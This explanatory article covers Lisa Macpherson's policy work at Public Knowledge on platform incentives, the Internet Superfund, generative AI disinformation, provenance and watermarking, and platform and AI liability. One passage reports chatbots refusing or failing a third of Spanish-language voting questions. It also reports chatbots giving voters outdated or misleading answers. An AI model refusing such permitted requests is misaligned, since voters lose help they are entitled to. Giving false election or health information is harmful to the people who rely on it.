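# Lisa Macpherson's work on AI, democracy and information integrity at Public Knowledge

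## Who is Lisa Macpherson, and what does she think went wrong with online information?

Lisa Macpherson is the policy director of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, D.C. She works on how digital platforms and, more recently, generative AI have damaged the supply of reliable information in a democracy, and what lawmakers could do about it. She has published some of this work alone and some with colleagues. She also helped develop ideas that the organisation published as unsigned positions.

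Public Knowledge, which began work around 2001, supports free expression, an open internet and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. On copyright, it usually argues for limits on what owners can control. For example, it and the repair company iFixit won an exemption from US copyright law for people who repair ice cream machines. On speech, it first worried that platforms would take down too much, and do so without giving users a hearing, but its emphasis has since shifted. In January 2025, Macpherson and Wilsmann wrote in *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* that "free expression for all requires content moderation", because unchecked harassment drives people out of the conversation. Content moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or promote what users post. They still held that users who lose an account should learn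 why and be able to appeal.

Public Knowledge gets most of its money from foundations and caps any one corporation's gifts at 10 percent of its annual budget, but its 2024 corporate donors include many of the companies Macpherson writes about. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave at least $100,000, TikTok at least $50,000 and Amazon at least $25,000. Macpherson herself is listed as joint donor of a $10,000 gift. The corporate gifts are a potential conflict of interest, but she has proposed charging Google and Facebook for the clean-up of misinformation, and the 2025 primer supports antitrust action against both companies.

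Macpherson came to policy after more than 20 years in consumer marketing, including executive posts at Fisher-Price, Timberland, Hallmark and Custom Ink. In *Untangling the World Wide Web*, a Harvard profile, she said she belonged to the generation of marketers who built digital advertising, including the ads "that follow you all over the internet". She began to doubt what such advertising did to society, which led her to Harvard's Advanced Leadership Initiative, a programme for people with long careers behind them. She was a fellow and then a senior fellow there from 2019 to 2021, and said a course on digital platforms and journalism "changed my life".

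Public Knowledge took Macpherson on as a senior policy fellow in 2020. Almost two years later, it made her a permanent staff member with the title of senior policy analyst, which is why some descriptions still call her that. It promoted her to policy director, probably in the summer of 2024, since the announcement mentions her four years there. She still holds the post.

### How advertising shapes what people see

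Macpherson's diagnosis starts from what she knew as a buyer of advertising. A platform such as Facebook charges its users nothing and earns its money from advertisers. It sells them its users' attention, which Macpherson and Wilsmann call the platforms' "only inventory", and every extra minute of scrolling makes room for another ad. The company therefore has a reason to raise "engagement", the industry's word for time spent and for likes, shares, clicks and comments. It does so partly through ranking algorithms, which choose the posts each person sees and their order, using data about what that person and similar people responded to before.

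In the unsigned opening part of a series on regulating algorithms, Public Knowledge noted that posts which inflame or provoke people keep them on a site, "at least for a while". In *Go Local!*, her paper on local news, Macpherson (2023) says the result is a system that favours extreme content, clickbait headlines and culture battles over complicated local stories. People who want to spread something false only have to make the kind of content that such a system already promotes.

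Disinformation is false information that people knowingly spread, usually for power or profit, while misinformation is spread by people who don't know it is false. The same invented story can be disinformation when its author posts it and misinformation when a worried relative shares it. Macpherson is mainly concerned with disinformation because she thinks it does the most to destroy trust in democratic institutions, but her early proposals mostly use "misinformation" to cover both.

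In the second part of the algorithms series, published by Public Knowledge in March 2022, Macpherson sorts the harms into three groups: safety and well-being, economic justice, and democratic participation. Her examples of harm to safety and well-being include false claims that Black people were immune to COVID-19. For democratic participation, she points to at least 650,000 Facebook posts that attacked the integrity of the 2020 election before the assault on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. She also cites Facebook's admission that its own research found its algorithms made polarisation worse. She argues that all these harms fall hardest on communities that were already disadvantaged.

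The first steps of this argument are hardly in dispute, since advertising pays for these services and advertisers pay for attention. The last step is harder to establish. A count of 650,000 posts shows how much election falsehood was on Facebook, but not how much of it the ranking software promoted or how many minds it changed. Macpherson and Wilsmann acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the effects of platforms' moderation choices. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) questions common assumptions about how algorithms affect society and warns that most of the mandates lawmakers are considering would do more harm than good. Macpherson's own account also extends beyond advertising. In *Go Local!* she describes falsehoods that spread through cable television, talk radio and the president's podium, which the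 business model of social media cannot fully explain.

Macpherson told Simon that "you have to regulate" the companies. She reasoned that if the incentives drive the behaviour, someone has to change them, and the companies will not do it themselves.

### What the law rules out

Two pieces of US law limit every remedy she proposes. One is the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish or suppress speech. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Digital Fidelity and Friction*, this protection generally covers falsehoods, except in defamation suits and advertising. Congress could not, for example, simply order Facebook to delete lies about a vaccine. The amendment also protects the platforms, because courts have treated a company's choice to carry, label or demote a post as its own expression.

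The other limit is Section 230, a provision of 1996 that generally protects online services from liability for content supplied by others. A person whom a Facebook post defames can sue whoever wrote it, but generally not Facebook. Macpherson and Wilsmann defend the basic bargain. Without it, they argue, services would remove far more speech than they do now, simply to protect themselves. (Whether the shield covers what an AI system writes is a separate question.)

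Many lawmakers have tried to get round both obstacles by penalising platforms for promoting a post rather than for the post itself. Public Knowledge rejects this approach. In the first part of its series, it called liability for amplification "practically equivalent" to liability for the content itself, because a company that must answer for promoting a harmful post has to judge whether the post is harmful, and the safe course is to demote anything doubtful. After comparing eight policy frameworks in the third part, also unsigned, Public Knowledge recommended stronger competition policy, a national privacy law, transparency about algorithms and a dedicated digital regulator. A former associate general counsel at Google reached a compatible view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, arguing that many ways of regulating amplification also face serious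 constitutional hurdles and that the more promising ones rest on aims unrelated to what a post says, such as privacy or competition.

That leaves the money. A government that cannot tell platforms which claims to remove may still be able to make them pay for something.

### The Superfund for the Internet

Macpherson made her first major proposal during the pandemic, in a Public Knowledge post on May 11, 2020. The organisation had been tracking how platforms dealt with falsehoods about COVID-19, and had found them doing far more than they had ever said was possible. Facebook, for one, was working with over 60 fact-checking organisations. Macpherson gave the companies credit, but she noticed that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had put health falsehoods "in a different class" from others, and she expected the effort to fade once the emergency passed. She proposed making it compulsory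 and paying struggling newsrooms to do the work.

Macpherson modelled her proposal on the Superfund, the 1980 federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge’s Internet Superfund is a Vaccine Against Toxic Misinformation* (2020) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency finds the parties responsible for a contaminated site and either compels them to clean it up or bills them for the work. In Macpherson's version, platforms take the place of the chemical companies, and fact-checkers take the place of the clean-up crew.

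The comparison to pollution captures how a company can profit from an activity while the public bears part of the harm. It is weaker in other respects. A factory produces its own waste, but users write a platform's posts. Harmful information is also harder to measure than solvent in a river, and the Constitution protects much of it.

The detailed version followed in late 2020, in an unsigned text from Public Knowledge. A platform would have to contribute if it met five conditions:

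- It has its base in the United States.
- Its commercial value comes mainly from finding, displaying or distributing other people's content.
- Advertising brings in more than 85 percent of its revenue.
- That advertising revenue exceeds $1 billion a year.
- It has at least 1 billion monthly users worldwide.

Four services qualified by the group's count: Facebook with 2.7 billion users, YouTube with 2.0 billion, Instagram with 1.1 billion and Google search with 1.0 billion. At $1 per user per year, a figure Public Knowledge called "purely illustrative", they would have paid $6.8 billion together. At ten cents per user, the fund would have been $680 million. Twitter was not on the list, although the proposal cites the effect of Twitter's labels as evidence that fact-checking works.

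An independent body would hold the money and pay qualified news organisations for their checks, by the hour, by the amount of content or by the number completed. It would never look at the content. Each platform would choose its own fact-checkers and keep wide discretion over what to do with their findings. Public Knowledge wanted local newsrooms to do much of the work, partly because reporters already check claims against sources and partly because people trust local news. It cites a 2018 Poynter survey in which 76 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in local television news, against 55 percent for national network news. That trust is a reason to think people would listen to a correction, but it doesn't show that a small newsroom could assess a claim about vaccine chemistry.

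Most of this design exists to satisfy the First Amendment. In a set of answers to common objections, Public Knowledge argued that the law would require only that a fact-checking process exist, that the government would have no say in the verdicts, and that a fact-check is speech in reply to other speech. The argument is plausible, but no court has tested it. Giving platforms this discretion helps the scheme legally but weakens it in practice. A platform could pay its fee, pick an undemanding fact-checker and leave a false post near the top of the feed. Public Knowledge's main safeguard was to require companies to report on their practices and results, and to try alternatives if the results were poor.

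The evidence that fact-checking works was encouraging but came largely from the companies. Facebook reported that a story's future impressions fell by 80 percent once it was labelled "false", and Twitter reported that people quoted labelled election posts 29 percent less. Public Knowledge conceded that it knew of no academic study that had reproduced the combination of labels, demotion and warnings used on a live platform. Macpherson's May post had also said that labels may lead people to assume anything unlabelled is true. A bigger fund would reduce that problem by paying for more checks, but it could hardly pay to check everything.

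Public Knowledge's flat fee per user also fits poorly with Macpherson's own diagnosis. If advertising rewards divisive content, a remedy should make that content less profitable, but the fee stays the same whether a platform promotes falsehoods or buries them. The one direct incentive that Public Knowledge claimed for the fee was to delete fake accounts, which would lower the user count. *Misinformation as Information Pollution* (2023) uses the same analogy to propose a Pigouvian tax instead, which charges a company for the harm it causes others. A platform that controlled misinformation better would owe less. This fits the advertising diagnosis more closely, but somebody would have to measure how much misinformation each platform carries, and Public Knowledge had chosen to count users precisely to avoid this. In May 2020 Macpherson had also written that advertising revenue "isn't really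 the direct source of the problem", which is in tension with her later account.

The proposal was incomplete when it first appeared. On the day of the first post, Cole (2020) reported in *'Superfund' Floated To Clean Up Online 'Toxic Junk'* that the proposal's cost and method of payment were unclear, and that Macpherson expected model legislation soon. The later text included a formula for the payments but did not set the amount of the fee or specify how far a platform would have to act on a fact-check.

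The idea drew some political interest but did not become law. Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing in May 2020 that it "intrigued" her, and Public Knowledge's chief executive, Chris Lewis, named the Senate and House commerce committees as the place to begin. Macpherson developed the plan in a paper under her own name, which a joint initiative of Wikimedia and Yale Law School published in a collection on regulatory responses to misinformation. In January 2025 she and Wilsmann still described it as a proposal, but by then mainly as one way to pay for news. They added that a federal tax on platforms for the same purpose "would work in a similar way", although in 2020 she had preferred a fee to a tax.

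## What does generative AI add to disinformation, and would labels and provenance records help?

Macpherson had been working on disinformation for about two years when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, then caused new alarm. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Macpherson (2023) wrote that these systems would let more people produce believable disinformation, more cheaply, and make it harder to detect. Investigators had often recognised foreign propaganda by its bad grammar and cultural gaffes, and she expected AI to remove those clues.

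Her conclusion was less alarming than her title. She wrote that few of the solutions she favoured were specific to AI, and she wanted policy to address the harm from disinformation whether it came from AI, Photoshop, troll farms "or your uncle Frank". The First Amendment protects most disinformation however it is made, and many people use the same AI tools for harmless or useful purposes. She ended with "Let's not waste a crisis, even if it's a false one", and asked policymakers to turn the new attention to older problems with platforms and local news.

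A case from January 2024 shows how a rule about harm can work. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission already had robocall rules that apply with or without AI, and it fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

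### Testing the three claims

The magician's $1 recording supports Macpherson's claims about access and cost. Sceptics mostly accept that AI makes fakes cheaper, but they doubt that producing them was ever the hard part. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023) that the main obstacle is distribution, because someone who can write a thousand false articles still has to get people to read them.

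In *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that limited demand keeps the average internet user from seeing much misinformation, although there is plenty of it. A small group of very active people consumes most of it, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans, and they can already find as much as they want. Better fakes would not reach most other people, who get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI could also improve reliable news, which is so much more common that the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh the improvement. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies.

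After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan compared the predictions with actual cases. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined all 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read typed messages to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

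People who made fakes often didn't use AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or staging, as AI-generated ones. In one video, somebody slowed Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words.

The count is good evidence against the fear that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, but it is weaker evidence about Macpherson's claims. A journalist can list a fake only after someone notices it, so the database cannot show how many went undetected. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many entries, and a German Marshall Fund list with an earlier start date had 133. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimate the cost of each fake separately. A few hundred dollars per video would stop most people who want a thousand, even though it will not stop a campaign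 that wants one.

The larger disagreement is about persuasion. Macpherson wrote in 2023 that researchers had proven that machine-generated propaganda could sway opinions. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that political persuasion achieves little in real campaigns, citing an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. A text may persuade people who read it in an experiment, but a campaign also has to get their attention while its opponents compete for it. By January 2025, Macpherson and Wilsmann wrote that AI did not so far seem to have produced entirely new disinformation narratives, though they still worried about its scale and speed.

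### What happened in 2025 and 2026

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why creators used fewer deceptive deepfakes than many people expected. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Those risks are smaller for foreign operators who use false names.

OpenAI bans such operators when it catches them and publishes reports on what they did. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described two campaigns for The Record in October. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The local people they recruited apparently did not know who they were working for and seem to have produced much of the published research without AI.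 The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under the false names. This supports Macpherson's point about detection, since awkward English might once have made an editor suspicious. But the campaign's AI-written social media comments drew little response. It reached readers through real publications, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, so distribution was still the main constraint.

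OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, described a similar case from August, in which Russian accounts promoted a supposed expert institute without relying on deepfakes or large numbers of bots. These reports cover only the operators that OpenAI caught, and the company has an interest in showing that its product gave them little help.

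Chatbots also sometimes give false answers to people who ask honest questions. In the 2023 debate, Macpherson mentioned these "hallucinations" only in passing, and Simon, Altay and Mercier left them outside their main argument, but the problem became more important in 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported a test of seven AI services before the US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were inaccurate or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

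Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner reported that 32 percent of answers to voting questions asked in Spanish were refusals, errors or blank responses, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15 percent of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

The wrong answers are misinformation because nobody intends them. An "AI-generated" label would not help a person who already knows that a chatbot wrote the answer, but better sources might. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides for the Washington Post and found that errors often came from websites that also seemed to have used AI. Macpherson described a similar worry in 2023, when she imagined websites training each other on false information and then feeding it to the public. States United Democracy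 Center (2026) found that chatbots had improved but still sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

### How detectors, watermarks and signed records work

A platform that wants to label AI content first has to identify it. One option is a detector, a program trained on many examples of human and AI work to estimate how likely it is that AI made a new item. It needs no cooperation from the item's maker, but it can be wrong. OpenAI withdrew its text detector because of low accuracy. Macpherson also noted that most detectors struggle with languages other than English, and that people can defeat some of them by cropping, shrinking or resaving an image.

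When most images are real, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more real images than AI-made ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded images are AI-made, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the real ones. It will flag 90 AI-made images and 495 real ones.

Watermarking places a hidden signal in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later. An image generator can do this by changing pixels in a pattern that people cannot see. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would add a watermark called SynthID to its images, and said that the signal could survive screenshots. Its public checking tool looks for OpenAI's own marks, so a blank result does not mean that a picture is real. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark. A watermark could also help to discredit a real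 photograph, if someone had an AI tool make a trivial change to it and then pointed to the mark in the new copy as evidence that the original was fake.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, media and consumer-product companies. A camera or program that follows the standard writes a record of how it made the file. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Other software can then check the signature with a matching public key.

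A valid signature on a provenance record shows who or what signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the caption is true or that nobody staged the scene. The record is usually stored as metadata, which is easy to remove.

The table follows a real photograph and an AI image of the same subject, a flooded street.

| Step | Real photograph | AI image |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | A C2PA camera signs a record of the device and time. An ordinary phone may add no signature. | A participating generator adds a watermark and a signed record. Another generator may add neither. |
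| Editing | Compatible software adds the crop to the record and signs it again. Other software may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches. | The same happens to the record. The watermark may survive the crop. |
| Upload | The platform may display the record, ignore it or strip it out. | A platform that finds the watermark or the record can add an AI label. |
| Screenshot | The new file has no signed record. | The new file has no signed record, but it may still contain the watermark. |

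By the last step, the real photograph has lost its provenance record, while the AI image may still carry a watermark. If the AI generator adds no watermark, neither screenshot carries any record of where its image came from.

### Authenticating what is real

Macpherson and Wilsmann would rather authenticate genuine content than mark everything synthetic. In Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part IV*, they wrote that watermarking deserved more study but was "not yet up to the task". Their reasons are largely about incentives, since a newspaper or election office that wants people to trust its pictures has a reason to sign them, but a propagandist has no reason to mark a fake. They also feared that marking synthetic content would make any unmarked fake more powerful. Macpherson had seen a similar problem with fact-checking labels in 2020.

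Authentication could also reduce the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as an AI fake. Macpherson and Wilsmann think generative AI has increased this advantage, and Kapoor and Narayanan also consider it a real danger. Simon, Altay and Mercier are less sure that the technology matters much. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017, well before today's generators, and they argue that partisanship and existing trust largely determine whether such a denial works. A signature would help people willing to check it, but it may do little to persuade a loyal supporter.

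Provenance records may lead people to distrust anything unsigned. A witness with an old phone may have the only video of a police assault. Another witness may strip the metadata from a recording to avoid being identified. If newsrooms and officials routinely sign their material, a politician could dismiss either video because it has no signature.

In 2024, a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration circulated as if it were recent. It looked like a deepfake because her mouth did not seem to match her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. Verdict reported that the footage was real but came from a 2015 rally. A signed date would have shown that the video was old, but a missing signature would have been a poor reason to call the speech fake.

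Part IV of the primer does not answer this objection. The best reply in Public Knowledge's other work is that provenance should not be the only way to establish trust. An unsigned summary from Public Knowledge recommends using provenance tools alongside community notes and other fact-checking. In an unsigned letter to the president's science advisers, Public Knowledge (2023) called support for local news the single most important way to ensure access to trustworthy information. A local reporter could help verify a video that has no provenance record by speaking to the witness and visiting the street it shows, but probably not within the video's first few hours online.

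### Four bills in Congress

The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require labels on election-related AI content during the 120 days before an election. It would exempt minor alterations and potentially parody or satire. The argument for it is that voters already see disclaimers on political advertising and should also know when the images are artificial. Macpherson and Wilsmann thought it was a reasonable attempt to balance transparency with free speech, but criticised the time limit because disinformation can do serious damage after the vote, as it did in 2020. The version they discussed lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

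The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money (The Lobby News, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, 2025). Macpherson and Wilsmann objected that the bill treated all AI content as deceptive, and that candidates could use it to sue critics, journalists and nonprofits.

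They were writing before senators introduced the current version in March 2025, and the first objection does not fit that version well. According to BillTrack50 (2025), the test is whether the content appears authentic and would fundamentally change a reasonable person's understanding of what a candidate said or did. The risk of lawsuits against critics is harder to dismiss, since even a weak case can be expensive to defend against. OpenAI, a donor to Public Knowledge, supports the bill as a way to advance transparency. The bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee in June 2026.

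Neither bill would cover the slowed-down video of Harris, because its maker did not use AI. A narrow rule about AI in elections may be easier to pass and to defend in court, but it departs from Macpherson's principle that the harm matters more than the tool.

The NO FAKES Act has made the most progress. It covers digital replicas, which are digitally made or altered images, videos or recordings that realistically but falsely depict a real person. McDermott (2026) explains in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* that the bill would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor, argues in Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan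 NO FAKES Act* (2026) that students and "everyday Americans" need this protection as much as artists do.

Macpherson and Wilsmann opposed an earlier version of the NO FAKES Act. They argued that an intellectual property right was a poor remedy for non-economic harms such as humiliation, and that the threat of liability would lead platforms to remove too much. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 bill on June 18. In July, Siler (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act* that it was going to the full Senate.

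Public Knowledge favours provenance records, but it objected to how the COPIED Act would use them. The bill aims to help people recognise content that AI has created or altered. Once an owner attached provenance information to a copyrighted work, however, nobody could use that work to train an AI model or make new works with AI without permission. Supporters can argue that creators need a practical way to refuse such uses. In *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, Public Knowledge argued that the permission requirement would give owners too much control over new expression. The bill was still in committee when Public Knowledge wrote about it in 2025.

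Some other governments have adopted labelling rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic content in a form that software can read, and generally requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed more time for systems already on the market. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to provide a free detection tool. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must show provenance data from January 2027 and must not knowingly strip it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record provenance when they take a picture, which is close to what Macpherson and Wilsmann recommended.

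## What should platforms and AI companies be held responsible for?

Provenance records can help people judge a picture, but they don't constrain the companies that decide how many people see it. Macpherson and Wilsmann addressed those companies in their January 2025 primer, after a year spent revisiting Public Knowledge's earlier work on content moderation. To avoid conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, they focused nearly all of their remedies on the promises a company makes, the competition it faces, its product design, its data collection and how much it discloses, rather than on posts.

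### Promises, competition, privacy and transparency

A platform's terms of service are a contract that mostly protects the platform. Macpherson and Wilsmann want platforms to have rules that users can understand, apply them consistently and let users appeal against decisions. They generally support a "consumer protection theory", under which a company that announces a rule against harassment and then ignores it has defrauded its users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could sue the company and would be enforcing a contract that the company already has with its users.

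A 2024 case shows how such a claim can work. YOLO, an app for sending anonymous messages through Snapchat, had promised to unmask or ban abusive users. The family of a boy who killed himself after threats and harassment argued that YOLO had misrepresented its terms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the misrepresentation claim proceed but rejected the family's argument that anonymous messaging was inherently dangerous. The theory is limited because a company can avoid liability by promising less. Macpherson and Wilsmann also admit that a term like "hate speech" is open to interpretation, and that officials could take action against a platform simply because they disagree with how it applied its rules.

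Companies have more reason to care about their moderation rules when dissatisfied users can leave. Nearly 4 billion people use at least one Meta product, and anyone who quits loses contact with friends and followers there. Threads, Meta's rival to X, let people bring their Instagram connections and gained 100 million users in five days. Macpherson and Wilsmann therefore support the ACCESS Act, a bill to make large platforms interoperable, so that people on different services could message each other as Gmail and Outlook users do. They also support antitrust suits and a ban on large platforms favouring their own products. Each company would still choose its own moderation rules, and users could choose between companies. Some users would choose a platform with hardly any moderation, but Macpherson and Wilsmann expect such platforms to struggle to attract advertisers, as X did.

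A national privacy law would limit the data companies can use to profile people. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, 270,000 Facebook users agreed to share their data through a personality quiz, and a political consultancy obtained data on around 30 million people connected to them. Macpherson and Wilsmann would let companies collect only the data they need, require informed consent and allow individuals to sue. These rules would apply regardless of what people say online. The two want the law to cover adults as well as children, because a platform that must treat children differently has to collect more data to identify them.

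The last of these remedies is transparency about algorithms. X has demoted posts that contain links, and Meta has demoted news by default. The authors think users should know about such decisions and have a choice. They support the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers access to platform data through a National Science Foundation programme and make companies disclose information about advertising and viral posts. Companies could keep their ranking systems. Researchers could measure how much a platform promotes falsehoods instead of only counting them, which would help fill a gap in Macpherson's own diagnosis. Congress had not voted on the bill when the primer came out.

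### Three claims, and a test for telling them apart

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a product that has a dangerous design or lacks a proper warning. Macpherson and Wilsmann would apply it to features that keep people on a platform or connect them with dangerous strangers. Their test is whether a claim requires "knowledge of, or reference to" particular harmful content. If it does, they regard it as a claim about speech, which Section 230 and the First Amendment probably bar.

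Suppose a teenager sues over infinite scroll, the feature that endlessly loads new posts in a feed. She says it made her lose months of sleep. Her claim passes the test because it doesn't depend on the content of any post, since the feed would be endless even if it showed only recipes. She must still prove that the feature caused her harm. The model for this kind of case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three people died in a high-speed crash after Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed, and the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that the filter itself encouraged reckless driving.

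Suppose instead that the app recommends a video of a dangerous stunt and the teenager copies it. Her claim fails the test because it depends on what the video showed. Public Knowledge's *Lawsuit Seeking Social Media Accountability for Buffalo Shooter Misses the Mark* made this point about a suit which argued that recommendation algorithms had helped to radicalise a mass murderer. It noted that nobody would want liability for promoting "harmless fluff". But after a 10-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended, the Third Circuit ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression and that Section 230 did not cover it. Public Knowledge had joined a brief on the other side, arguing that choosing and arranging other people's posts is what publishers do.

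Infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations are harder to separate than these examples suggest. A court in Washington, D.C., allowed a case against Meta to proceed over personalisation algorithms, infinite scroll and alerts because the claims did not rest on "any particular third-party content". That reasoning is close to Macpherson and Wilsmann's own test, yet they exclude algorithmic recommendations from their definition of product design. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026) treats engagement-based algorithms as a design matter because they predict what will hold each person's attention and adjust to every pause and click. A plaintiff could object to that process without objecting to any post. Macpherson and Wilsmann have a practical reason for the exclusion, because they fear that too much content would be removed, but their test alone does not justify it.

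Their definition also means the theory does little about disinformation. People who scroll less may see fewer falsehoods, but only because they see less of everything. Public Knowledge's proposal to remove Section 230 immunity for advertisements would more directly address falsehoods that someone pays to promote. Platforms do business with advertisers and can check an ad before running it, which they cannot do with most posts. A court would still consider how much each company knew, and the First Amendment would still protect many false political ads.

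For the third claim, suppose the teenager asks a chatbot about a pain in her chest and it wrongly tells her that she can wait to get help. Her case is entirely about content, but no other user wrote that content. *Sorry Sydney*, an early Public Knowledge response to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, argued that Section 230 protects the publishing of other people's material, while a language model generates new material. Even if the user and the people who wrote the training data count as co-creators, Section 230 does not cover content that a company helps to develop "in whole or in part". Public Knowledge compared the company to someone who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes one, and who cannot escape liability by explaining where the ideas came from.

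Public Knowledge also thought extending the shield to AI would be wrong. Matt Perault, a professor who agreed that the current law does not protect language models, had warned that expensive lawsuits would make companies restrict their products. Public Knowledge replied that small restaurants also find food-poisoning suits harder to defend than large chains do, and that this does not justify making it easier to poison people. It was willing to reconsider if the benefits of AI became clear and frivolous suits seemed to be holding them back. Chatbots have become far more useful since then, but the lack of a guaranteed shield has not stopped companies from releasing them.

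### Where AI companies stand in 2026

American law has not settled the question. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes a range of cases, from those where the user is the source of the harmful content and the company keeps its protection from liability to those where the company materially contributed to what made the content harmful. A chatbot that corrects the spelling in a user's libellous letter is probably near the first end, and one that invents a crime is near the second. Jess Miers, then at the trade group Chamber of Progress, took a broader view of the protection. She argued that the output depends entirely on what the user asks for, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. Her argument is stronger when a user requests a lie than when a user asks an honest question and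 gets a false answer.

A case much like the teenager's is already in court. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Even without Section 230, such a plaintiff must show that the company owed him a duty and caused his injury. OpenAI has contested duty in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

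A German court has gone further in a case over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams, making connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating the claims, Techdirt reported in July 2026. The ruling doesn't bind American judges, but its reasoning is close to Public Knowledge's.

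Congress has not resolved the issue either. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI altogether, but it did not become law. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) argues that a blanket exclusion would be a mistake even if AI companies usually deserve no protection, because responsibility is not always clear. EFF would also let courts decide case by case. Macpherson and Wilsmann allow for some of this uncertainty, since they write only that Section 230 protection "generally speaking" does not and should not apply.

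### Can design rules avoid regulating speech?

The design claim has done well in court since the primer appeared. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm to a 20-year-old woman who traced her social media addiction to childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a child-safety case. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles trial judge refused to overturn the verdict and that Meta appealed in July.

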